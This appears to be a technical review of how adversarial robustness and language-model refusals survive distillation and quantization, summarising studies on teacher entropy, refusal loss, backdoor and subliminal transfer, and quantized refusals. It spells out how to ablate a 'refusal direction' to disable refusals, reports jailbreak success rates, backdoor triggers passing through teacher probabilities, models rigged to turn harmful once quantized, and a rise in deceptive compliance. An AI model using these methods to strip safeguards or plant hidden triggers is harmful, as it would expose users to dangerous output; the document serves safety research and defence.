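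According to the theorem, with high probability, the student learns u from either teacher. With the good teacher, the student's responses to noise stay as small as they were at the start, and its error under attack approaches zero on new images with u. With the bad teacher, the student memorises noise from at least one image with v, and its error under attack is at least about 50%, no better than guessing.

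Lee and Chung prove that ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way when the data includes images with v, because true labels are as confident as the bad teacher's predictions. This fits well with their earlier measurements, in which ResNet-18 students distilled from the Gowal teacher with ARD, IAD, RSLAD or AKD scored between 40.6% and 41.0%, while ordinary adversarial training gave 40.85%.

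The proof relies on restrictive assumptions, however:

- The student is a two-layer network whose weights are fixed so that it can never respond to v, whereas a real small network may learn a difficult feature partially.
- Only a handful of training images contain v. About 10% of CIFAR-10 is robustly unlearnable for ResNet-18.
- Each patch must contain more numbers than roughly the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images that would be 2.5 billion, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.
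- During training the attacker can alter only the patch with the signal, and the error in the theorem covers only new images with u.

The theorem therefore describes one possible mechanism and can't predict a real student's score. But the pattern also appears outside the proof's conditions. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones, robust accuracy on new images fell with ordinary adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher, but stayed stable with the Chen teacher.

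### Testing the theory with five distillation methods

Lee and Chung then compared a low-entropy and a high-entropy teacher across five methods. The low-entropy teacher, a larger model from the same source as the Gowal teacher, scored 66.10% on AutoAttack and had an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. The high-entropy teacher, a larger model from the same source as the Chen teacher, scored 57.71% and had an average entropy of 1.882. A teacher that split the remaining probability evenly among the other classes would have an entropy of 0.059 if it gave the leading class about 99%, and 1.882 if it gave that class about 46%.

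| Method | Student's robust accuracy, low-entropy teacher | Student's robust accuracy, high-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

Changing the teacher changed the result by at least 8 points with every method, while changing the method changed it by at most 5.5 points with either teacher. Average accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same for the two teachers (84.33% and 85.10%), so a developer who checked only that would have missed the difference in robustness.

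These scores come from the end of training, when the low-entropy teacher's students had fallen an average of 7.23 points from their peak and the other students 0.53 points. Adding these losses back to the final results under 20-step PGD gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%, which cuts the gap between the two groups from 12.5 points to 5.8. A developer can therefore avoid much of the damage by saving the student at its peak, as measured on images not used in the final test.

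### Selecting a teacher by its entropy

Training 60 models to find the unlearnable images would be impractical for most developers. Lee and Chung's selection rule, the Unlearnable-Entropy Criterion, approximates the set with one model. In practice, a developer would:

1. List the teachers that are more robust than the student's design can become through direct hardening.
2. Train one network of the student's design with ordinary adversarial training and save it at its peak robust accuracy.
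3. Attack every training image with 10-step PGD on this reference network, and keep the attacked images that it misclassifies.
4. Run each candidate teacher on those attacked images and average the entropy of its outputs.
5. Distil from the teacher with the highest average, then test the student with AutoAttack.

The first step is essential because a useless network that assigns every class a 10% probability would have the highest possible entropy. Artificially softened labels aren't a substitute, since Zi and colleagues got poor results with them. The procedure needs only one adversarial training run, however many teachers there are, and the reference network can also serve as the directly hardened model to compare the student against.

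Lee and Chung applied the criterion to 19 CIFAR-10 teachers with a ResNet-18 student. The correlation between a teacher's entropy and its student's robust accuracy was above 0.9, whether the reference network came from ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. The teacher's own robust accuracy was no use for picking a good teacher. For the four teachers in the first table, the criterion gives the following order:

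| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student's robust accuracy at 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1.906 | 80.18% | 72.03% | 55.47% |
| Rebuffi | 1.582 | 81.42% | 71.13% | 53.48% |
| Bartoldson | 0.872 | 79.89% | 66.70% | 44.39% |
| Gowal | 0.198 | 79.46% | 65.47% | 41.85% |

The criterion gives the right order at 4/255 and 8/255. At 2/255 the Rebuffi teacher comes first and all four students are within 2 points of one another, as would be expected from the theory when almost no images are unlearnable. The criterion is therefore of little use against very small perturbations.

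The 19 teachers also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because several share authors and training methods. Both high-entropy teachers in the closest comparisons came from the same work, so something else about their training may have helped. Lee and Chung found unlearnable images in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet too, but they tested the correlation only on CIFAR-10. It is unknown whether the correlation holds for ImageNet or for students much smaller than ResNet-18.

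The experiments didn't include language models, and applying the criterion to them would take more than a change of data set. A chatbot has no fixed perturbation limit and usually no single correct answer, so there is no obvious equivalent of the unlearnable set. Entropy would also measure something different, because a language model that is certain to refuse a request can still have high entropy if it could begin the refusal with many different words. If the entropy instead came from a split between refusing and complying, a student that matched the teacher's probabilities would learn to comply some of the time.

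## Distilling a language model and keeping its refusals

Image classifiers stayed robust through distillation when developers attacked the student with adversarial inputs throughout its training. Developers seldom do this when they distill a language model. They usually train the student on the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, such as maths problems or summaries. The student may lose the teacher's refusals of harmful requests, and the training loss doesn't show whether it has.

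### Why the classifier results do not carry over directly

The students in the image experiments were trained to match the teacher's full probabilities. Many language-model students are trained only on text the teacher wrote, partly because companies that sell access to a model often withhold its probabilities. If a teacher would refuse a borderline request 30% of the time, the student can't learn that rate from a single answer, which either refuses or complies.

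The students also start from different points. An image student typically starts with random weights, so any robustness it has comes from its training as a student. A language-model student is typically a working model already, often with its own safety training. If it answers more harmful requests than its teacher after distillation, it may have lost its own refusals or failed to learn the teacher's.

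To tell whether distillation weakened a student's refusals, developers need to know how often the student answered harmful requests beforehand, as well as how often the teacher does. Suppose the teacher answers 3% of harmful requests and the distilled student answers 20%. If the student answered 5% before distillation, the training weakened its refusals, and the developer should change the training. If it already answered 20%, the training did no harm, but the developer needs to add safety examples. A student that began as a base model, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse, had few refusals to lose.

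### Refusal as a single point of failure

Refusals are easy to lose partly because of how models produce them. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" by averaging the activations over harmful prompts that the model refuses, then subtracting the average over harmless prompts:

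$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h(x)]$$

Here h(x) is the activations for prompt x at a chosen layer and token. To switch the feature off, they remove the part of the activations that lies along r:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

If h were (3, 4) and r were (1, 0), for example, h′ would be (0, 4).

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed this direction from four chat models, and the attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts rose sharply. They also tried six kinds of jailbreak, all of which reduced the activation along the same direction, by up to 83%. Other researchers have found several features involved in refusal, but removing one still disabled refusal. Coalson and Hong call this design fail-open, like an electric lock that releases the door when the power fails.

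Such a mechanism is probably also easy to damage by accident. When a student model trains only on ordinary tasks, the loss does not reward it for keeping the refusal direction intact, so changes that help with those tasks can weaken refusal unnoticed.

Coalson and Hong propose spreading refusal over several independent pathways. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
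2. Remove it from the activations on harmful prompts, along with every direction found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while those directions are missing.

Each round forces the model to base its refusals on something new. For most models, the training loss is

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x;\ \text{directions removed}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

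where f_θ is the model in training, f₀ is the original model, x is a harmful prompt with refusal y, and x′ is one of 4,700 harmless prompts. The second term, weighted by λ, is a distillation loss with the original model as the teacher, and it keeps the model's ordinary answers from drifting.

Across the six jailbreaks, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6%, with reductions of 90% to 97% in the five models tested. The hardened models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average. However, the jailbreaks only change the prompt, whereas distillation changes the weights and could weaken several pathways at once. Training a student on the hardened model's ordinary text also does not teach it to develop several pathways of its own.

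### Distilling for capability

In early 2025, DeepSeek released a set of smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its large model, DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues compared these distilled models with the original Qwen and Llama models. One attack tried to steer the model by ending a harmful request with text that imitates a model's own reasoning. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, this attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% of the time against the distilled model.

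The student seems to have lost safety it started with, since the Llama model had been through safety training and resisted the attack well. But part of the gap may have other causes. DeepSeek lists a later release, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as this student's starting model. Li and colleagues also score harmful reasoning, which counts against a student that reasons before it answers.

Training on R1's reasoning made other students, those based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, more resistant to text added to the request. The improvement was negligible for those based on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students both began as base models, so neither had much safety training to lose, but only the larger one became noticeably more resistant.

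The benefit also depended on where the attacker put the steering text. On a broader set of harmful requests, with the strongest version of the text at the end of the request, Qwen3-8B responded harmfully 16.1% of the time and its R1 student 9.0%. When the attacker put the same text at the beginning of the model's reply, which some services let users write, the rates were 36.5% for Qwen3-8B and 37.3% for the student. The student's final answers were also harmful more often there (22.5% against 17.8%).

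Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation systematically degrades safety. Their overall worst-case ranking supports this, with the R1 students consistently below their starting models, but the results for text added to the request don't, because some students improved there.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran a more controlled experiment. They distilled three small chat models from larger ones in the same families, using a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The training loss gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the reference answers. They tested each student before and after distillation, so any rise in attack success means that the student itself became less safe.

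Budathoki and colleagues also varied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each message. Chat models use special markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The team trained one version of each student with these markers and another on plain text, then tested both with the markers, as in normal use. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

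| Student | Test | Before distillation | After distillation on plain text | After distillation with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
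| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

With chat markers, all three students became less safe on both tests, although the training data was harmless. The teacher may not be the main cause, since training the Gemma and Qwen students on the same data without a teacher raised their SORRY-Bench rates by similar amounts.

Distillation with the markers also shifted the students' refusal directions and made their internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. Distillation on plain text had little effect on either. A plausible reason is that the students had learned to refuse in the chat format, so further training in that format overwrote that behaviour.

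Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most, but their follow-up test only weakly supports this. When the Llama and Gemma students trained with the markers while their teachers read plain text, attack success rose by only 1 to 2 points. The largest rises occurred only when both student and teacher used the markers. The Llama student's HarmBench rate rose by 17.6 points when both models used plain text, but hardly changed when their formats differed. One possible explanation is that students learn less overall from a teacher that reads a different format.

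Students distilled on plain text may also look safer because they learn less. The Gemma student's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain text and to 30.2 with chat markers, and the Qwen student showed a similar pattern. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because a Llama student distilled on plain text was both less useful and less safe than one trained with chat markers but no teacher. The Llama result doesn't rule it out for Gemma and Qwen. A developer choosing between templates should compare the students at points in training where they are equally useful.

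### Training a student on refusals

The obvious remedy is to distil the refusals too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), because safety training concentrates on English and translating a harmful request into another language can get around it. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller chat models on its responses. OpenAI doesn't release o1-mini's full probabilities, so these models learned from text alone.

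Zhang and colleagues then tested the students on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of them. The last column of the table shows a second experiment, in which the students trained only on the teacher's simple refusals.

| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all of the teacher's responses | After training on simple refusals only |
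|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the responses made Gemma much less safe. It avoided an unsafe answer on 95% of prompts before the training and 78.4% after. Its teacher, o1-mini, did so on 96.9%, so comparing Gemma only with its teacher would give a retention of 81% and hide the loss. Repeated runs confirmed the losses for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's small rise was not statistically significant, so that student failed to gain the teacher's safety. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

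Part of Qwen's loss of safety came from greater fluency. Before training, 87% of its answers to Swahili prompts were incoherent or irrelevant. Afterwards it gave fewer such answers and more unsafe ones, although the training data contained no Swahili. A student can therefore appear less safe in a language because it has become more fluent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest three explanations that may reinforce one another. First, many of o1-mini's responses were not plain refusals. Another model judged 57.2% to be simple refusals and 33.1% to be borderline, such as careful discussions of controversial history or of an unsafe role-play. The borderline responses are safe, but the student can learn from them how to engage with a dangerous subject. Second, the student may have copied and amplified the teacher's own failures. Third, training on a narrow task may have erased earlier learning. The students'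 accuracy on school maths problems fell by 5 to 8 points, which shows some forgetting.

The experiment with simple refusals supports the first explanation, since all three students did better than with the full set. It doesn't rule out the second, because the cleaning should have removed any unsafe answers from the teacher along with the borderline ones. The cleaned set was also smaller, so a fair comparison would need a random subset of the full set of the same size. General forgetting can't be the whole cause, because accuracy on maths stayed well below its original level even in the two students that became safer.

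### Where distilling refusals worked

The same experiment is evidence that safety distillation can succeed for Llama and Qwen. Training on simple refusals cut Llama's unsafe answers from 12.5% to 5.9%, closing 70% of the gap between the student and its teacher. Qwen's fell from 5.7% to 4.0%, closing 64% of the gap. Neither student was trained on the teacher's probabilities or reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Distilling Rule-Based Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2024) as an earlier case of distillation making a language model safer on English-language tasks.

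Alongside these gains, Llama's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 70.4% to 61.5%. A model trained only on refusals may also start to refuse harmless requests, and testing with harmful prompts couldn't show whether these students did.

Coalson and Hong's hardening method is one way to reduce both problems. It includes a form of self-distillation, in which a model trains on refusals it generated itself. Earlier methods often used refusals from another model, such as GPT-4. Coalson and Hong report that these can differ in tone and structure from the model's own answers, which makes it harder for the model to learn new ways of refusing. So they had the original model answer every training prompt, then used a keyword filter to remove harmful prompts it had answered and harmless prompts it had refused.

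The harmless prompts, including 200 that sound dangerous but aren't, help keep the model from refusing everything, and the distillation term on those prompts protects its ordinary abilities. Much of the improvement in robustness came from removing refusal directions during training, so the results don't show how well self-written refusals would work alone. But a developer could easily try the same data in ordinary distillation by having the student write the refusals before distillation begins and mixing them with the teacher's answers to ordinary requests. This can preserve refusals the student already has, but not teach it to refuse requests that only the teacher recognises as harmful.

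### Which unwanted traits pass to the student

Distillation can also pass on traits the developer doesn't know the teacher has. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teachers a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Here the rule was to refuse the request. They then distilled students on ordinary instructions, with no examples of the backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused prompts containing the trigger that transferred most successfully.

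| Teacher | Student | Student trained on the teacher's text | Student trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | Gemma, 2 billion | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teachers refused 99 to 100% of these prompts, and the students refused at most 1.5% of them before distillation. The backdoor hardly transferred to students trained on their teacher's text. Students trained on their teacher's probabilities did acquire it, though less often when they were smaller than the teacher.

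The trigger consisted of three common words, "name", "difference" and "many", which also appear in ordinary prompts. If two of them together raise the teacher's probability of refusing to 2%, for example, its written answer will still almost always be normal, so a student that trains on the written answers learns nothing about the backdoor. A student that trains to match the teacher's probabilities is exposed to the 2% every time those two words appear together.

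Knowledge was easier to pass on. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on difficult science questions and distilled them on the same ordinary instructions. Students that learned from the teacher's text improved by an average of 4.8 points on a related set of questions. One student was also tested with an otherwise identical teacher that had not seen the questions, and it did not improve. Training students only on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote also raised scores, by 3.2 points on average, but in the one student checked, more than half of the gain also appeared with a teacher that had not seen the questions.

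Mansurov and colleagues explain the difference by how often each trait affects the teacher's output. New knowledge slightly changes many predictions, whereas a backdoor changes almost nothing when the trigger is absent. Refusal of harmful requests is conditional in the same way, so a student should learn little about when to refuse from the teacher's ordinary answers. It could learn more from the teacher's probabilities, but only if the training prompts are close enough to harmful ones that the teacher might refuse. However, Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous manuscript, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, which reports that matching a teacher's probabilities damaged students' safety more than training on its text.

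Harmless text can still pass on a general weakening of refusal. Subliminal learning is the transfer of traits through apparently unrelated data. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* by weakening the refusal direction in two chat models by controlled amounts. They had each weakened model (the teacher) answer harmless prompts from a set of 1,000, then trained a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on the answers. They then tested teachers and students on 100 harmful requests.

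| Strength of weakening | Llama-2 teacher's attack success rate | Llama-2 student's | Qwen2.5 teacher's | Qwen2.5 student's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

To measure the share of the damage that passed on, König and colleagues divided the student's increase in attack success by the teacher's:

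$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of weakened teacher} - \text{student of normal teacher}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{normal teacher}}$$

At the strongest setting, τ was (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama-2. The Llama-2 student stayed safe until its teacher had lost almost all its refusals, while the Qwen2.5 student became steadily less safe. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's stronger safety training may explain the difference, though two models aren't enough to confirm it.

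This result is compatible with the backdoor's failure to pass through text. The weakening was active in every answer the teacher wrote, so it could leave traces throughout the data even though the prompts were harmless. However, the experiment did not include teachers altered in a random direction for comparison, so other kinds of disturbance might damage students just as much. The result also applies only when teacher and student start from the same model, which earlier research found to be a condition for subliminal learning. A developer who derives a small variant from a large parent doesn't usually meet this condition, but one who distills a fine-tuned model back into its original version does.

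The students of the normal teachers had attack success rates only 1 to 2 points above those of their teachers, well within the margin of error for 100 prompts. Distillation on ordinary text therefore doesn't always destroy refusals. However, these students had little to change because they trained on answers from an identical model, whereas Budathoki and colleagues trained their students on reference answers and a larger teacher's probabilities.

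### Whether unauthorised distillation leaves safeguards behind

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models distilled without permission were "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), made the stronger claim that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to such models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed more narrowly that companies had in practice released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

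Some safeguards, such as the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Claude, can't transfer through distillation. Refusals are also unlikely to transfer through the exchanges that unauthorised distillers collect. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, targeting skills such as software engineering and long tasks. Such exchanges give Claude little reason to refuse, and experiments by Mansurov and colleagues suggest that conditional behaviour hardly transfers through ordinary text.

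But an outsider who wants a model's refusals can transfer them. Zhang and colleagues had only text from o1-mini, and training on its simple refusals made two of their three students safer. An unauthorised student may also already refuse some requests before distillation, and its developer can add safety training later. Its safety therefore depends largely on its developer's choices, so "do not transfer" is too strong as a general rule. The October claim is consistent with this because it concerns the models that companies released. Testing those models against the originals would show whether the claim is true.

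The February and September publications give no test results for the refusals of any model distilled from Claude. The September report does describe internal research that found distillation from a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures or method for this finding. A direct test would measure dangerous capabilities and attack success in copies of one model before and after training them on Claude's exchanges.

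A teacher's safeguards can also limit what a distiller copies. According to the September report, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, but the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

A company authorised to distil a model can lose the model's refusals in the same way as an unauthorised one, unless it includes refusals in the training and tests the student afterwards. DeepSeek was distilling its own model when it produced the R1 students, and Budathoki and colleagues used openly available teachers and harmless data. The Frontier Model Forum, which shares Anthropic's concern about unauthorised distillation, describes authorised distillation mainly in terms of its benefits, but these experiments don't support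 such a sharp division between the two.

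## Quantizing a hardened model

Quantization starts from the parent model's weights and changes each one slightly, so a hardened model should keep more of its robustness than under clean distillation. In the most direct test on an image classifier, rounding to 4 bits left measured robustness intact. For language models, results range from no measurable loss to the loss of most refusals.

### What rounding does to a weight

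The simplest method takes a group of weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and divides the range between them into equal steps. With b bits per weight, the step s and the rounded weight ŵ are

$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad \hat{w} = w_{\min} + s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{s}\right)$$

If the weights run from −0.7 to 0.8, four bits allow 16 values 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.40. Eight bits allow 256 values about 0.006 apart, so the same weight becomes about 0.3706, and the error is about 50 times smaller.

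One unusually large weight makes rounding worse for the whole group. If the largest weight were 3.8 instead of 0.8, the 4-bit steps would be 0.3 wide and 0.37 would become 0.50. Developers therefore use small groups, often of 128 weights, each with its own range.

Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also consider how much each weight matters. Both run the model on a small sample of text, called calibration data. In tests by Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, the sample had 128 items. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer. If W is a layer's weights and X its inputs on the calibration text, GPTQ looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to the original:

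$$\min_{\hat{W}} \|WX - \hat{W}X\|^2$$

After rounding some weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error.

Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest activations. For example, rounding 0.37 to one decimal place gives 0.4, an error of 0.03. Doubling it first gives 0.74, which rounds to 0.7, and halving that gives 0.35, an error of 0.02.

Neither GPTQ nor AWQ has a specific term for refusals. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, the methods cannot account for which errors would affect the model's response to such requests.

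### Why a small error can flip a refusal

The first few words of a chatbot's reply often determine whether it refuses. Suppose the first word of a refusal scores 5.0 and the first word of a compliant answer scores 4.9. A rounding error that shifts the gap by 0.2 toward the compliant answer turns the whole reply from a refusal into an answer. On an ordinary question, the same shift might only swap one suitable opening for another. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, random errors can also turn far more refusals into answers than answers into refusals.

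In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured such flips in 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They quantized the key-value cache, which holds intermediate values for the text so far, and left the weights unchanged. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%.

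Xu and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. Perplexity depends on all the dimensions of the model's internal values, while refusal depends on a few directions. Let α be the average signal energy per dimension in those directions, divided by the average over all dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratios are then related by

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{refusal}} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{all}}$$

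An α between 0.001 and 0.01 would make refusal 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise, which would explain the observed gap.

They found no cache precision that was safe for every model. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. The number format also mattered. Two 8-bit floating-point formats in vLLM, a program for serving language models, flipped 30.3% and 7.1% of Qwen's refusals, compared with 0.2% for evenly spaced 8-bit values.

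The explanation is less well supported for quantized weights. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared the refusal directions of original models with those of their AWQ and GPTQ versions. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every case, even for versions that had lost more than half of their refusals. Neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this difference did not distinguish the dangerous versions from the rest. These internal measurements can't yet replace testing the model's behaviour.

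### Adversarially trained image classifiers

Early research on quantized classifiers reached opposite conclusions. In 2017, masked gradients made networks with 1-bit weights seem to resist attacks. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) argued that quantized networks are more vulnerable because a small change to the image grows as it passes through the layers. It proposed a training penalty to limit this growth.

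In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) attribute the disagreement to differences in procedure, especially whether and when developers add adversarial training. They adversarially trained a small network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10, then quantized both its weights and activations in several ways. The table gives robust accuracy under a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255.

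| What followed adversarial training | Precision | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 bits | 77.06% | 46.43% |
| Rounding | 8 bits | 76.95% | 46.58% |
| Rounding | 4 bits | 76.16% | 47.84% |
| Quantization with training on unaltered images | 4 bits | 88.95% | 0.10% |
| The same training without quantization | 32 bits | 90.93% | 0.00% |
| Quantization with adversarial training | 4 bits | 76.18% | 48.48% |
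| Quantization with distillation from the hardened network | 4 bits | 74.40% | 45.10% |

Rounding alone preserved the measured robustness. Further training on unaltered images destroyed it whether or not the model was quantized, so the training caused the loss. That training also raised ordinary accuracy by about 12 points, the same warning sign as in clean distillation. Developers often add such training to recover accuracy lost at low precision, so the label "4-bit quantization" doesn't show whether the procedure preserves robustness.

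The small rise from 46.43% to 47.84%, a retention of 103%, is provisional until someone tests the hardened networks with AutoAttack. Li, Meng and colleagues write that robustness falls as precision decreases, but their results for rounding show no such fall. They tested these networks only with PGD, and rounding activations can mask the gradients that PGD uses. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023) reports that one quantization method, applied to networks without adversarial training, did well against single-step and PGD attacks but was vulnerable to AutoAttack.

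Rounding to fewer than 4 bits is riskier. Li, Meng and colleagues' 2-bit version of the hardened network failed to converge. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020), which focuses on 3-bit weights, found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as weight precision fell, possibly because adversarial training reshapes the boundaries between classes without allowing for how rounding will move them. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) reports the same pattern, but also that choosing the quantization settings carefully for each layer recovered much of the robustness.

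### An adversarially trained language model at 4 bits

Few studies directly test adversarially trained language models after quantization, but *MixAT* (2025) does. The MixAT method trains a model to refuse harmful requests that have been persuasively reworded, and it also perturbs the numbers that represent the words. An earlier method, CAT, uses only the perturbations. In the test, Zephyr-7B received 40 harmful requests, both plainly and through six kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

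| Version of Zephyr-7B | Full precision | Quantized to 4 bits after training | Trained and tested at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 100% | – |
| CAT | 90.0% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Quantization clearly did not erase the hardening, since six of 40 requests (15.0%) succeeded against the quantized model, while every request succeeded against the model without adversarial training. Nine (22.5%) had succeeded against the hardened model before quantization, but the drop could easily be chance. With so few requests, the quantized model's true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%, so a small loss of robustness is also possible. The result covers one model with 7 billion parameters, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 57.9% to 56.3%.

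*MixAT* also cites research showing that someone can manipulate a model so that it behaves safely at full precision but harmfully once quantized. This matters mainly to companies that quantize models they didn't train.

### The Qwen3 audit

Most other evidence on language models concerns refusals learned through general safety training. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B with three quantized versions. Two were made by simple rounding, to 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (INT4), and the third was made with AWQ. They ran four tests with 300 prompts each and used another language model as the judge. SORRY-Bench contains dangerous, illegal or inappropriate requests, and DeceptionBench tests whether the model is willing to deceive. InFoBench measures how well the model follows precise instructions, and WildChat measures how well it handles ordinary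 requests from real users.

| Test | 16 bits | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, harmful compliance | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |
| DeceptionBench, deceptive compliance | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
| InFoBench, success | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |
| WildChat, success | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% |

The rise in deceptive compliance at INT4 is the clearest loss of safety, with a 95% interval of about +3 to +19 points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. On SORRY-Bench, the rise from 14.67% to 19.00% could be chance, since the interval is about −2 to +10 points. AWQ's fall to 11.00% could also be chance, with an interval of about −9 to +2 points.

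A second comparison adds evidence that INT4 weakened refusals. On 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, scored by a judge trained for that test, harmful compliance rose from 35.92% to 44.13%, an increase of 8.21 points with an interval of about +2 to +15. This judge's rates are more than twice the first judge's, so scores from the two can't be combined.

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization does more damage on subtle requests, such as those in DeceptionBench, than on blatant ones. The rise was 6.7 points larger on DeceptionBench than on SORRY-Bench, but the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. In their multiple-choice tests, INT4 lowered scores by 4.4 points on general knowledge, 3 on social bias and 5.4 on ethics, and raised truthfulness by 0.4. These tests didn't show safety declining more than general ability, and they don't measure refusal because the model has to pick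 from fixed answers.

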